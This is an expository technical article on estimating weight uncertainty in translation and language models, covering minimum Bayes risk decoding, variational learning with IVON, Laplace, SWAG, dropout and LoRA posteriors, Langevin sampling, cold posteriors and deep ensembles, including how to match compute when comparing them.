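# Deep ensembles and weight-space posteriors for uncertainty in sequence-to-sequence models, and how to match compute when comparing them

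## Background: sequence models and uncertainty about their weights

A sequence-to-sequence model is a neural network that turns one sequence into another, such as a German sentence into an English one or a news article into a summary. Its output depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training. A finite training set doesn't fully determine the weights, because many settings fit it about equally well, and these settings can translate a new sentence differently.

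To estimate how much uncertainty about the weights matters for a given input, one can train several models and compare them, or estimate a probability distribution over the weights and draw models from it. *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (Malinin and Gales, 2020) notes that most of the early work dealt with tasks such as image classification. In those tasks the output is one label from a fixed list, but the number of possible translations of a sentence is practically unlimited, which makes uncertainty harder to define and increases the computation needed to measure it.

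### The probability of a whole output

These models handle text as tokens, meaning words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the input $x$ and the tokens produced so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The probability of a complete output $y$ is the product of those next-token probabilities:

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{L} p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

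Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $y_t$ for the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ for all the tokens before it. The last token is an end marker, so the product includes the probability of stopping there. Researchers call this product the autoregressive factorization. An output of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 has probability 0.18. The probability falls quickly with length. For example, an output of twenty tokens with probability 0.7 each has a probability below 0.001. Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of $-\log p_\theta$ over the tokens that actually come next in the training data.

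The standard design for translation is the encoder-decoder. An encoder network turns the source sentence into a list of vectors, and a decoder network uses them to produce each target token. A language model does the same job with a single network. The prompt (such as an article plus an instruction to summarize it) takes the place of $x$, and the formula is unchanged. Both count as sequence-to-sequence models here, and some studies use both. Daheim, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk*, trained translation models from scratch, fine-tuned a small language model and prompted larger ones without further training.

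*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) compares public language models by their next-token loss on web text from August 2026, without generating any text. This measures the individual factors in the product above precisely. But a lower loss does not guarantee a better translation, so such results need some care when applied to generated text.

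### From probabilities to one output

A user wants one translation from the model's distribution. The simplest way to get one is to sample tokens one at a time, each according to its probability given the source and the tokens already drawn, until the end marker comes up. Samples represent the distribution faithfully, but a single sample is often a mediocre translation. In *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, Eikema and Aziz (2020) trained translation models between English and each of German, Nepali and Sinhala. On the test sets, an average sample scored 22.4 on METEOR, a 0-to-100 measure of agreement with a human reference, while beam search scored 28.6.

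Beam search looks for the most probable output. At each step it extends its partial outputs by every possible token and keeps the $k$ most probable results, where $k$ is often five. This is a heuristic, and it can discard a good translation early because the first word is improbable.

The most probable output is often a bad translation, so a better search would not solve the problem. Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar (2022), in *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding*, found that translation quality peaked at a beam of four and then fell sharply as the beam widened. Even a beam of 500 missed the most probable output for more than a fifth of the sentences in every language pair. Earlier work found that the most probable output is the empty string for many inputs.

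Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding drops the search for the most probable output. It generates a set of candidates, the hypothesis set $\mathcal{H}$, and chooses the one that is on average most similar to the rest:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}|} \sum_{r \in \mathcal{H}} u(h, r)$$

The function $u$ is a similarity score. In *Noisy-Channel Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) tested four common ones: BLEU, which counts shared words and short phrases; chrF, which counts shared runs of characters; BERTScore, which compares vector representations of the words; and COMET, a network trained to predict human ratings. They note that the candidates usually serve both as the options to choose from and as substitutes for the unavailable human reference.

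Suppose a model produces three English candidates for a German sentence about a train. The numbers below are invented.

| Candidate | Probability | Similarity to A | Similarity to B | Similarity to C | Average over the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "The train leaves at half past nine." | 0.04 | – | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| B: "The train departs at 9:30." | 0.05 | 0.8 | – | 0.2 | 0.50 |
| C: "The train." | 0.06 | 0.3 | 0.2 | – | 0.25 |

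A search for the most probable output returns C, which leaves out the time, while MBR decoding returns A. (The formula also compares each candidate with itself, but this adds the same amount to every row and doesn't affect the choice.) A candidate that the model samples twice appears in the set twice and counts twice in the scores, which is how the model's probabilities affect the decision.

Each call to $u$ is one utility evaluation. Three candidates need nine of them, and a hundred candidates need ten thousand.

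Eikema and Aziz note that picking the most probable output is a kind of MBR decoding, with a similarity score of 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else. This score is harsh for language, where exact matches can be rare. When they drew 1,000 samples for each Sinhala test sentence, all 1,000 English translations were different for 87.3% of the sentences. A softer score also gives a translation credit for samples that are nearly identical to it. With only 30 samples, their MBR decoder scored higher than beam search on Nepali and Sinhala (26.0 against 24.3 METEOR) and lower on German (34.4 against 37.1).

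MBR decoding has since performed better with stronger similarity scores, and Eikema, Rutkiewicz and Giulianelli (2025), in *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, report that it regularly outperforms the older methods. They explain that it suits translation in particular because acceptable translations of a sentence resemble each other, which may not be true of acceptable answers to an open-ended request. In one of their examples, the prompt asks a support agent for either repair steps or a warranty email, but not both, and standard MBR decoding picks a candidate that mixes the two.

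### Two kinds of uncertainty

"My friend has arrived" translates into French as "Mon ami est arrivé" if the friend is a man and "Mon amie est arrivée" if the friend is a woman. The English sentence doesn't give the friend's gender, and more training data wouldn't supply it. Uncertainty like this, which remains however good the model is, is called aleatoric uncertainty.

The German sentence "Schaue um dich herum" means "Look around you". In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles (2017) report that a system trained only on text about information technology translated it as "Switches to paused". Another of their single-domain systems produced "Take heed of your own souls". The German is not ambiguous, but these systems lacked the right kind of training data. Uncertainty from such a gap is epistemic, meaning that more data or a better model could reduce it.

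Translation models often produce fluent output unrelated to the source when the input comes from an unfamiliar domain. *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation* (2020) reports that a manual count for German-to-English found such hallucinations in 33–35% of translations from unfamiliar domains and 1–2% from the familiar one. *Toward domain-specific machine translation and quality estimation systems* (2026) still lists domain mismatch among the field's open challenges. Mismatch can also involve language, and *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a model trained mostly on English that is given text in a language with little training data.

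*Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* (Ott, Auli and colleagues, 2018) is the classic study of aleatoric uncertainty in translation. It separates intrinsic uncertainty, the ambiguity of translation itself, from extrinsic uncertainty, the noise introduced when collecting training data. One example of intrinsic uncertainty is the sentence "(The President cut off the speaker)", which occurs almost 800 times in a standard English–French training set, with 36 different translations. The model's probabilities for these translations closely matched how often human translators used them.

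Most sentences occur only once, though, and for these the match is worse. Ott and colleagues collected ten extra human translations for each of 500 sentences and scored pairs of them against each other with BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100. Pairs of human translations into French scored 44.5 on average, while pairs of samples from the model scored 28.6. For German the figures were 32.1 and 24.2. So the model spreads its probability over a wider range of translations than humans produce. Even 10,000 samples per sentence covered only 24.9% of the probability. This spread reflects both real ambiguity and the model's imperfect learning of the task.

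Ambiguity also depends on the task. Stahlberg and colleagues measured it by how much human references for the same input differ, and found far more of it in translation than in grammar correction. In grammar correction, the most probable output held about 40% of the probability on average, and beam search with a beam wider than ten always found it.

Extrinsic noise complicates this distinction. In 1.1–2.0% of the training pairs that Ott and colleagues examined, the "translation" was largely a copy of the source. The model learns to give the first copied word a low probability, but after about three copied tokens the rest of the copy becomes nearly certain. A narrow beam drops the improbable start, while a wide beam keeps it and ends up with a very probable copy. When Ott and colleagues added 1% of such copies to clean data, BLEU with a beam of 20 fell by 3.3 points.

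Whether that noise is aleatoric depends on whether we treat the kind of data as fixed. A perfect model of the noisy data would also copy sometimes, and more data of the same sort would not help, but they showed that filtering the data does. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) makes the general point that what counts as "aleatoric" often depends on what one has chosen not to predict. Similarly, the ambiguity in the French example may vanish if we add the previous sentence, which gives the friend's name.

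### Why one model's probabilities mix the two

Suppose an English-to-French model has produced "Mon" and now gives "ami" and "amie" a probability of 0.5 each. These probabilities could be correct for "My friend has arrived". A model that has not learned to use the word "her" could also give them for "My friend has lost her keys". The entropy, the usual measure of how spread out a distribution is, equals one bit in both cases, but it is entirely aleatoric in the first and entirely epistemic in the second. Because the probabilities are identical, no formula that uses only them can distinguish the two cases.

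Ravanbakhsh and colleagues give the general version. Let $X$ be a context, $Y$ the actual next token and $q_X$ the model's next-token distribution. The model's average loss is the entropy of the true distribution of $Y$ given $X$ plus the average divergence of $q_X$ from that distribution. A better model could remove only the divergence.

Now suppose the model is fully calibrated, so that a token with a stated probability of 70% turns up in 70% of the contexts where the model makes that exact prediction. The average loss then equals the average entropy of the model's own predictions, and the split becomes

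$$\mathbb{E}\,[H(q_X)] = H(Y \mid X) + I(Y; X \mid q_X)$$

The term $H(Y \mid X)$ is the aleatoric part. The term $I(Y; X \mid q_X)$ is the epistemic part, the information about the next token that the context contains and the prediction misses. A single model gives only the left-hand side, even if it is calibrated. For example, a model that ignores the context and always predicts the overall frequency of each word is perfectly calibrated, but its failure is almost entirely epistemic.

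Calibration seems to be a good enough assumption for next-token prediction on ordinary text. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues recalibrated 45 public model checkpoints, the loss fell by less than 0.34%.

The problem is worse on unfamiliar input. The distribution sometimes flattens, as one would hope. In the Eikema and Aziz experiments, 1,000 samples covered between 16.4% and 57.8% of the probability on text like the training data, but under 1% on the Nepali and Sinhala test sets. But a model can also become more confident. When Malinin and Gales fed French and German sentences to English-to-German translators, the models copied the input with high confidence. Their predictions had lower entropy on this foreign input than on normal English, so using high entropy to detect unfamiliar input would have flagged normal English more readily than the foreign sentences.

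MBR decoding with one model helps only partly. Müller and Sennrich (2021), in *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation*, found that it reduced hallucinations relative to beam search, since a hallucinated candidate seldom resembles the others. When about 10% of the training pairs were copies, beam search returned copies around half the time and MBR decoding less than 10% of the time. With a model trained on medical text, however, MBR decoding beat beam search in only two of four unfamiliar domains. MBR decoding finds the consensus of one model's samples, which can be poor if the model's weights are poor for the input.

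To isolate the uncertainty that comes from a model's weights, one has to vary the weights. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) does this by switching between several fine-tuned versions of one language model while holding the prompt and decoding method fixed. It treats prompt phrasing and decoding method as separate sources of uncertainty. According to the paper, the components do not add up to a total, because an ambiguous prompt also makes decoding more variable.

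### Averaging over the weights

Probability theory has a standard recipe for uncertainty about weights. Start with a prior $p(\theta)$, a distribution over weights before seeing any data. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the distribution after seeing the training data $\mathcal{D}$:

$$p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}) = \frac{p(\mathcal{D} \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)}{\int p(\mathcal{D} \mid \theta')\, p(\theta')\, d\theta'}$$

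Weights that make the training data probable get more of the posterior. To predict, one averages the predictions of all possible weights according to their posterior probability. In practice this means drawing $M$ settings $\theta^{(1)}, \dots, \theta^{(M)}$ and taking the mean:

$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \int p_\theta(y \mid x)\, p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D})\, d\theta \approx \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} p_{\theta^{(m)}}(y \mid x)$$

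If the source gives no clue whether to choose "Mon ami" or "Mon amie", every good setting of the weights should assign each a probability of roughly 0.5. If the model has instead seen too few examples with "her", some settings may assign one of them 0.9 and others may assign it 0.1. The average is 0.5 in both cases, but comparing the individual predictions can tell the cases apart. Averaging the probabilities of whole outputs, as in the formula, generally gives a different result from averaging at every token.

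Nobody can compute the exact posterior for a network of realistic size. The integral in the denominator runs over every possible setting of the weights, and it has no closed form because the network is not a simple function of its weights. The larger translator that Daheim and colleagues trained has about 261 million weights. Trying just two values for each weight would give $2^{261{,}000{,}000}$ settings, and scoring each setting takes a pass over millions of sentence pairs. Sampling methods avoid computing the denominator, but they still have to explore the same space.

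Two substitutes for the exact weight posterior are common. An approximate posterior is a distribution that is easier to work with, usually a Gaussian centred on one trained solution, from which ensemble members are sampled. A deep ensemble instead trains several models of the same design independently, from different random seeds, and uses them as the members.

In the experiments of Daheim and colleagues, learning a Gaussian posterior took almost no more compute than one ordinary training run, whereas a deep ensemble of four takes four runs. At translation time, both methods run four models instead of one. A single model could use that extra compute too. On English-to-German translation, they found that one model improved from 23.37 to 24.30 BLEU by sampling 40 candidates for MBR decoding instead of 20, which took 1,600 utility evaluations instead of 400. A group of models that beats one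 model with 20 candidates may therefore do so because of the extra candidates. Any claim that ensembles beat posteriors, or that either beats a single model, depends on whether the comparison holds training compute, generated candidates, utility evaluations or memory equal.

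## Approximating a posterior over the weights

Most approximate posteriors take much more compute to fit than to sample from. Drawing a model from a Gaussian, for example, requires only one random number per weight.

### Learning a Gaussian during training

Variational learning picks a simple family of distributions, usually Gaussians, and searches it for the best match to the posterior. The search minimizes

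$$\mathcal{L}(q) = \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim q}\left[\bar\ell(\theta)\right] + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$$

where $q$ is the candidate distribution, $\bar\ell$ the average training loss per example and $p$ the prior. The first term favours weights with low loss. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $q$ has moved from the prior, and it stops $q$ from shrinking to a single point. If $\lambda$ equals the number of training examples $N$, and $q$ may take any shape, the minimum is the exact posterior.

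A full Gaussian over the 261 million weights of the larger translator in the Daheim experiments would have about $3 \times 10^{16}$ covariances. The usual choice drops all of them and gives each weight its own mean and variance. Even in this form, variational methods struggled on large networks until recently. Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, introduced an optimizer called IVON (Improved Variational Online Newton) that takes the place of Adam, the standard optimizer. Leaving out a few details, one training step goes like this:

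1. Draw weights $\theta$ from the current Gaussian by adding noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the mean $m$.
2. Compute the gradient $\hat g$ of the loss on a small batch of examples, at $\theta$ and not at $m$.
3. Estimate the curvature of the loss for each weight as $\hat h = \hat g\,(\theta - m)/\sigma^2$.
4. Update the running averages $g$ and $h$ with these new values.
5. Move the mean: $m \leftarrow m - \alpha\,(g + \delta m)/(h + \delta)$, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\delta$ the weight decay, a pull towards zero that acts as the prior.
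6. Set the new variance: $\sigma^2 = 1/(\lambda(h + \delta))$.

Step 3 works because the noise samples the slope on both sides of the mean. Suppose the loss for one weight is a parabola with curvature $a$ and its lowest point at $c$. The gradient at $\theta$ is then $a(\theta - c)$, which equals $a(\theta - m) + a(m - c)$. If we multiply this by $(\theta - m)/\sigma^2$ and average over many draws, the second term vanishes and the first gives $a$. A single estimate is very noisy and can be negative, so IVON averages $h$ over roughly 100,000 steps at the recommended setting and adds a small correction that keeps it positive.

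The variance formula gives a weight little noise if the loss rises steeply around it. With $\lambda$ at one million and a negligible $\delta$, a weight with curvature 0.1 gets a standard deviation of 0.003, and a weight with curvature 0.001 gets 0.03. Quadrupling $\lambda$ halves both, so $\lambda$ behaves like an inverse temperature of the weight distribution (unrelated to the temperature used when sampling tokens). The distribution that minimizes the objective for a general $\lambda$ is proportional to $p(\theta)\,p(\mathcal{D} \mid \theta)^{\lambda/N}$. If $\lambda$ is larger than $N$, every example counts more than once and the distribution is sharper than the Bayesian posterior, or "cold", while a $\lambda$ smaller than $N$ makes it wider, or "warm". Changing $\lambda$ after training rescales the noise but does not change the mean.

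The starting value of $h$ matters too. In an image-classification test with ten classes, Shen and colleagues got 92.7% accuracy by starting $h$ at 0.5 but only 9.9% by starting it at 0.001, which is about the level of random guessing.

They also trained GPT-2 models from scratch on about 50 billion tokens, the largest with 773 million weights. Using only the posterior mean, IVON reached a perplexity (the exponential of the loss, so lower is better) of 12.6, against 13.0 for AdamW, a common variant of Adam. Averaging the predictions of models drawn from the posterior helped further, but only with more than eight draws. From-scratch experiments have stayed at around this size. *SVRG and Beyond via Posterior Correction* (2025) describes training a 125-million-weight GPT-2 with IVON on the same amount of text.

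In *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning*, Venkatkrishna, Daheim and Gurevych (2026) began by using IVON to fine-tune two 7-billion-weight language models on about two million examples. Afterwards, fewer than 8% of the values in $h$ differed from their starting constant by more than 10%, so the Gaussian posterior had nearly the same variance for every weight. They suspect that the run was too short, which is plausible because, at the averaging rate that Shen and colleagues recommend, ten thousand steps replace only about a tenth of the starting value. A posterior from a brief fine-tuning run may therefore reflect the user's choice of $h_0$ and $\lambda$ more than the data.

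Much of the evidence for IVON comes from the group that developed it. One outside check is a 2021 competition that scored methods by how closely their predictions matched those of a reference posterior, which required a lot of computation. An early version of IVON won both tracks, using a mixture of several independently trained Gaussians.

### Laplace, SWAG and Monte Carlo dropout

The Laplace approximation is applied after ordinary training. It centers a Gaussian at the trained weights and sets its width from the curvature of the loss there, so the Gaussian is narrower where the curvature is higher. For a single weight, the variance has the same form as IVON's with $\lambda = N$, but Laplace uses the curvature only at the trained weights, while IVON averages it over the region around its mean throughout training. IVON's mean also settles where the average loss over that region is low.

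Cong, Daheim and colleagues (2025) note in *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning* that using Laplace on a language model requires an extra pass over the training data, which may no longer be available, and an approximation of the curvature. They tested two curvature approximations on a 3-billion-weight model that they had fine-tuned for six multiple-choice benchmarks. The one that kept some of the correlations between weights reduced the calibration error (the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy) from 18.7 to 8.2 points and barely changed accuracy. The other kept only a variance per weight, and it lowered accuracy by three points without improving calibration.

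Prediction is a bigger obstacle for translation. Laplace methods usually replace the network with a linear approximation around the trained weights, which requires the derivative of every output with respect to every weight in the posterior. A multiple-choice question has only a few outputs, but a translation model has one for each token in its vocabulary. With 32,000 tokens and 4.5 million weights, the method would need about 144 billion derivatives at every position.

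SWAG fits a Gaussian using the mean and variation of the weights the optimizer passes through near the end of training, as it moves around a low-loss region. For example, a weight that takes the values 0.48, 0.50, 0.52 and 0.50 gets a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of about 0.014. This takes little computation beyond the training run, but the spread depends on the learning rate as well as the data, because larger steps move the weights further. *Learning Adapter Rank via Symmetry Breaking* (Doyle, Hu and colleagues, 2025) mentions SWAG-LoRA, a version for language-model adapters.

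Dropout switches off a random fraction of a network's units at every training step. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on after training, so that each random pattern of missing units gives a different model. It requires no further fitting and stores only one set of weights. The dropout rate, which the user chooses, controls how much the models vary. For a sequence, the pattern has to stay the same from the first token to the last. If it changes at every token, the output no longer comes from a single model drawn from the distribution over models.

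Shen and colleagues compared all of these on a small image classifier with 272,000 weights. Their version of Laplace covered only the last layer.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Loss | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (SGD) | 91.86 | 0.288 | 0.040 |
| Laplace | 91.52 | 0.284 | 0.033 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 91.85 | 0.242 | 0.008 |
| SWAG | 92.45 | 0.230 | 0.024 |
| IVON | 92.71 | 0.219 | 0.008 |

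The differences in loss are clearer than those in accuracy. It is unclear whether this ranking holds for translation, because Daheim and colleagues tested only IVON there and left Laplace and SWAG to future work.

### A distribution over a small adapter

For a large pretrained model, the cheaper option is to put the distribution on a LoRA adapter. LoRA keeps each pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it:

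$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, it has about 16.8 million weights. A rank-eight adapter, with eight columns in $B$ and eight rows in $A$, has 65,536. Each extra member adds only its adapter to memory, but every member still needs its own run through most of the network.

The simplest Bayesian version gives every entry of $A$ and $B$ its own Gaussian. Cong and colleagues did this with IVON on the same multiple-choice benchmarks. Averaging ten drawn adapters raised accuracy from 79.5% to 80.7% and cut the calibration error from 18.7 to 10.1 points. Before drawing, they set the 10% of adapter weights with the largest variance to zero, because draws of these uncertain weights could damage the model. They note that the product of two Gaussian matrices is not Gaussian, so the distribution over the full weight matrix is not Gaussian either.

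Other versions use far fewer random quantities. Doyle and colleagues give each of the adapter's rank components a single noise level, shared by all its weights. On six benchmarks with a 7-billion-weight model, this usually improved calibration much more than Monte Carlo dropout on the adapter did, but on one benchmark, of yes-or-no questions, calibration was worse than with a plain adapter. *Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) draws a small random matrix, passes it through a learned transformation so that the result need not be Gaussian, and expands it into the adapter. This adds about 0.42 million parameters and was applied to models with up to 30 billion weights.

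All the members share $W_0$, which limits how they can differ. The difference between two members in any weight matrix has rank at most $2r$, where $r$ is the adapter's rank. If the pretrained model misinterprets a German idiom that never occurs in the fine-tuning data, adapter training will probably do little to make the members differ on that idiom. They may then all mistranslate it in the same way, and their agreement would make the ensemble look confident.

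Adapter posteriors still react to unfamiliar input. Cong and colleagues fine-tuned a model on general science questions and tested it on college-level chemistry, physics, biology, computer science and mathematics. Using adapters sampled from the posterior made the model less overconfident, with a calibration error of 12.0 points compared with 34.2 for ordinary training, but accuracy was about 42% with both.

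Daheim and colleagues found that a single Gaussian over the weights did better, relative to an ensemble, with adapters than with full translation models trained from scratch. They hypothesize that a distribution over an adapter's weights is easier to learn than one over all of a model's weights.

### Sampling with Markov chains

Markov chain Monte Carlo draws samples of the weights without a formula for the approximate posterior. It moves through weight space by a random rule that, in the long run, visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. The rule needs only the gradient of $\log p(\mathcal{D} \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)$, so the denominator in Bayes' rule is not needed. The weights saved along the way are the members.

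On neural networks, chains that start from random weights often get stuck in regions of low probability. Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues (2025), in *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles*, avoid this by first training several networks separately and then starting one chain from each. The chain follows

$$d\theta = u\,dt, \qquad du = (1 - uu^\top)\left(\frac{\nabla \log p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D})}{d-1}\,dt + \eta\, dW\right)$$

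Here $u$ is a unit vector giving the chain's direction of motion, $d$ is the number of weights and $dW$ is random noise. The factor $(1 - uu^\top)$ removes the components of the gradient and the noise along $u$, so they turn the chain without changing its speed. The constant $\eta$ controls how quickly the noise randomizes the direction.

Sommer and colleagues trace the error to three sources: the chain may not have settled yet, its steps have a finite size, and the number of saved samples is limited. The step-size error is usually corrected with an accept-or-reject test after each move, but in large networks this test forces the chain to take tiny steps. They omit the test and choose a step size small enough that the step-size error is minor compared with the other two.

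Each chain takes 50,000 warm-up steps and 10,000 sampling steps. Each step computes two gradients over the whole training set, so a chain makes 120,000 passes over the data. The method was up to ten times faster than earlier samplers on small networks, but it requires too much compute to be practical for a translation model trained on millions of sentence pairs.

Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*, compute each gradient on a small batch instead and let the resulting gradient noise replace the deliberate noise $\eta\,dW$. They show that the chain still targets the right distribution if the noise is equally strong in every direction. Real gradient noise is uneven, which can cause a large bias. On one ten-dimensional test distribution, their bias measure rose from 0.003 with even noise to 0.245 when the noise strength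 varied between dimensions. They reduced it to 0.038 by keeping a running estimate of the noise for each weight and rescaling the gradients to even it out. The full-data sampler had a bias of 0.0001 on the same test, so the small-batch sampler is faster but less accurate.

A sampler makes no assumption about the posterior's shape, so it can follow a curved or lopsided region that a Gaussian would fit badly, but it requires storing every sample as a complete set of weights. For a 261-million-weight translator at four bytes per weight, a thousand samples take about a terabyte, while a Gaussian with one variance per weight takes two gigabytes and can be sampled any number of times. Neighbouring samples in a chain are also similar, so a thousand of them carry much less information than a thousand independent draws.

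Sommer and Rügamer (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers should now prefer sampling to fitted approximations. They report that sampling from a good starting point takes about as long as the training that produced that point, whereas older methods took 10 or 100 times as long. Their examples include image models with 11 to 73 million weights and an 8-billion-weight language model in which the sampler varied 218 million weights. Compared with ordinary training, sampling made that language model better at recognizing unfamiliar text but raised its loss on English from 4.20 to 4.40. None of their examples is a translation or summarization model.

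### Why most methods stay near one solution

The Laplace approximation uses the curvature around one trained model, SWAG uses the weights from the end of one training run, and Monte Carlo dropout uses versions of one network with some units dropped. Variational learning could in principle settle anywhere in weight space, but a Gaussian has a single peak, and stretching it over two solutions would put much of its probability on the weights between them.

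Those weights are often useless. For example, a network with two hidden units can compute $\tanh(x) - \tanh(-x)$ with input weights $1$ and $-1$ and output weights $1$ and $-1$. Swapping the two units gives a second set of weights that computes the same function. Halfway between the two sets, all four weights are zero, and so is the output. A Gaussian wide enough to cover both sets would also cover many networks that perform this badly. The loss term in the objective penalizes this, so the best fit is a narrow Gaussian around one of the two sets.

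In this example, covering only one of the two solutions loses nothing because both make identical predictions. A narrow Gaussian misses uncertainty in the predictions only when other solutions fit the training data equally well but translate new sentences differently.

Markov chain sampling doesn't assume a fixed shape for the posterior, but in a large network the chain also tends to stay near its starting point. The Langevin methods therefore start several chains from separately trained networks. This relies on separate training runs reaching different solutions, a claim the next section examines.

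### Cold posteriors

If the model, the prior and the computation were all correct, setting $\lambda = N$ would give the best predictions on average. But researchers have often found that a colder posterior predicts better. This cold posterior effect has several competing explanations.

Researchers first suspected a mismatch between the prior and the likelihood. The usual prior treats all weights as independent Gaussians with the same variance, and it may favour functions unlike real data. A larger $\lambda$ lets the data outweigh such a prior. Sommer and Rügamer think this explanation is mostly wrong, and point to recent work that gets strong results with these simple priors. They attribute much of the effect to two other causes. One is data augmentation, which trains a classifier on flipped or cropped copies of its images. The copies add information that isn't counted in $N$, so the posterior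 is too wide. The other is the choice of likelihood for classification. If the standard likelihood treats carefully checked labels as noisier than they are, sharpening the posterior compensates. On this view, the Bayesian posterior is a sound target, and the errors come from how people set up the problem.

Both causes come from research on classification, and translation models rarely train on flipped or cropped inputs. A simpler mistake in language tasks is to count sentences as examples when the loss is averaged over tokens. If $\bar\ell$ is the average loss per token, the Bayesian value of $\lambda$ is the number of training tokens. With a million sentences of 25 tokens each, setting $\lambda$ to one million gives a posterior that is 25 times too warm. Raising $\lambda$ to 25 million only restores the ordinary posterior, so better translations at that value are not evidence for a colder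 one.

The variance formula suggests another reason when there are few members. If the loss is roughly a parabola around the mean, the noise on each weight raises the average loss by $h/(2\lambda(h+\delta))$, which is at most $1/(2\lambda)$. For $d$ weights, the total increase is at most $d/(2\lambda)$. With 261 million weights and $\lambda$ at 100 million, a drawn model's average loss could rise by up to 1.3 per token, enough to multiply its perplexity by 3.7. For an adapter with 0.9 million weights, the limit at the same $\lambda$ is 0.0045. The true increase may be much smaller, because many weights hardly affect the loss. Averaging over many draws can make up for the damage to each one, but averaging over four may not. This fits Shen and colleagues' findings that GPT-2 needed more than eight draws to improve on its mean, and that a $\lambda$ above $N$ helped when they fine-tuned on very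 small datasets.

The measured gains from cooling can be modest. On the college-level questions, Cong and colleagues raised accuracy from 41.8% to 42.9% by making $\lambda$ five times larger at test time, with almost no change in calibration. Removing the noise altogether gave 42.4%. Standard errors on individual subjects were mostly between 0.5 and 2 points, so these differences are weak evidence.

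In translation, Daheim and colleagues instead lowered $\lambda$ to make the drawn models differ more, which could improve the combined translations. Models drawn with a higher $\lambda$ are better individually but more alike, and an ensemble gains little from near-copies. The best $\lambda$ therefore depends on how many models one combines and how. Venkatkrishna and colleagues used several drawn models together to generate practice answers for reinforcement learning. Their average score on mathematics benchmarks was 44.0 with a $\lambda$ of $10^9$ and 41.4 with $10^{10}$, but with $10^8$ training collapsed and the score was zero. They advise tuning $\lambda$ separately for each model, which adds trial runs to the training compute.

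## Deep ensembles and whether they approximate a posterior

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed deep ensembles as an alternative to the posterior approximations of the time, which were harder to implement and slower to train. The procedure is short:

1. Choose one network design and one training set.
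2. Give each of $M$ networks its own random starting weights.
3. Train each network separately on all the data, in its own random order.
4. To predict, run all $M$ networks and average their probabilities with equal weight.

They recommended five members by default. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, still gives five as the common choice, with diminishing returns beyond that. The training runs are independent, so they can run at the same time on different machines.

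Many older ensembles trained each member on a bootstrap sample, $N$ random draws with replacement from the $N$ training examples. Such a sample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bootstrapping made neural networks worse, and that random starting weights and a random data order made the members different enough.

### Cheaper ways to get members

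A snapshot ensemble takes all its members from one training run. The learning rate falls almost to zero, the program saves a copy of the weights, and the learning rate then rises sharply to move the weights elsewhere. Repeating this gives several members for roughly the compute of training one.

Late branching trains one model most of the way, copies it, and then continues training each copy with a different data order. If the copies separate after 80% of training, four members take $0.8 + 4 \times 0.2 = 1.6$ training runs instead of four.

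A LoRA ensemble consists of several adapters trained on the same pretrained model, each with different random starting values and a different data order. Pretraining happens only once, regardless of the number of members.

These methods save compute in training but not at translation time. Their members also share part of their training, which could make them more alike than the members of a deep ensemble. How much that matters depends on why ensembles work.

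### The argument from several solutions

The usual explanation has four premises:

- The loss surface of a large network has many good solutions.
- Independent training runs reach different ones.
- These solutions make different predictions on new inputs.
- Models drawn from a Gaussian around one solution all predict much as that solution does.

If all four are true, an ensemble can reveal uncertainty that a Gaussian misses. Much of the evidence comes from *Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019), which studied image classifiers.

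Fort and colleagues trained the same network from different random starts. The weight vectors they got were nearly perpendicular to each other, yet the networks were about equally accurate. Because networks that differ only in the order of their hidden units make the same predictions, the researchers counted two solutions as different only if their predictions differed.

One objection is that the solutions may not be separate. The loss is high on the straight line between two trained networks, but earlier studies found a curved path of low loss between every pair they tried, so the solutions may lie in one connected region of low loss. Fort and colleagues traced such a path and found that accuracy stayed fairly constant along it while the predictions changed a lot. Even if there is only one region, a method that stays in a small part of it will miss some of the predictions that fit the data.

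Fort and colleagues tested whether training runs reach different solutions by varying the starting weights and the data order separately. Both made the networks' predictions differ, but the starting weights had the larger effect.

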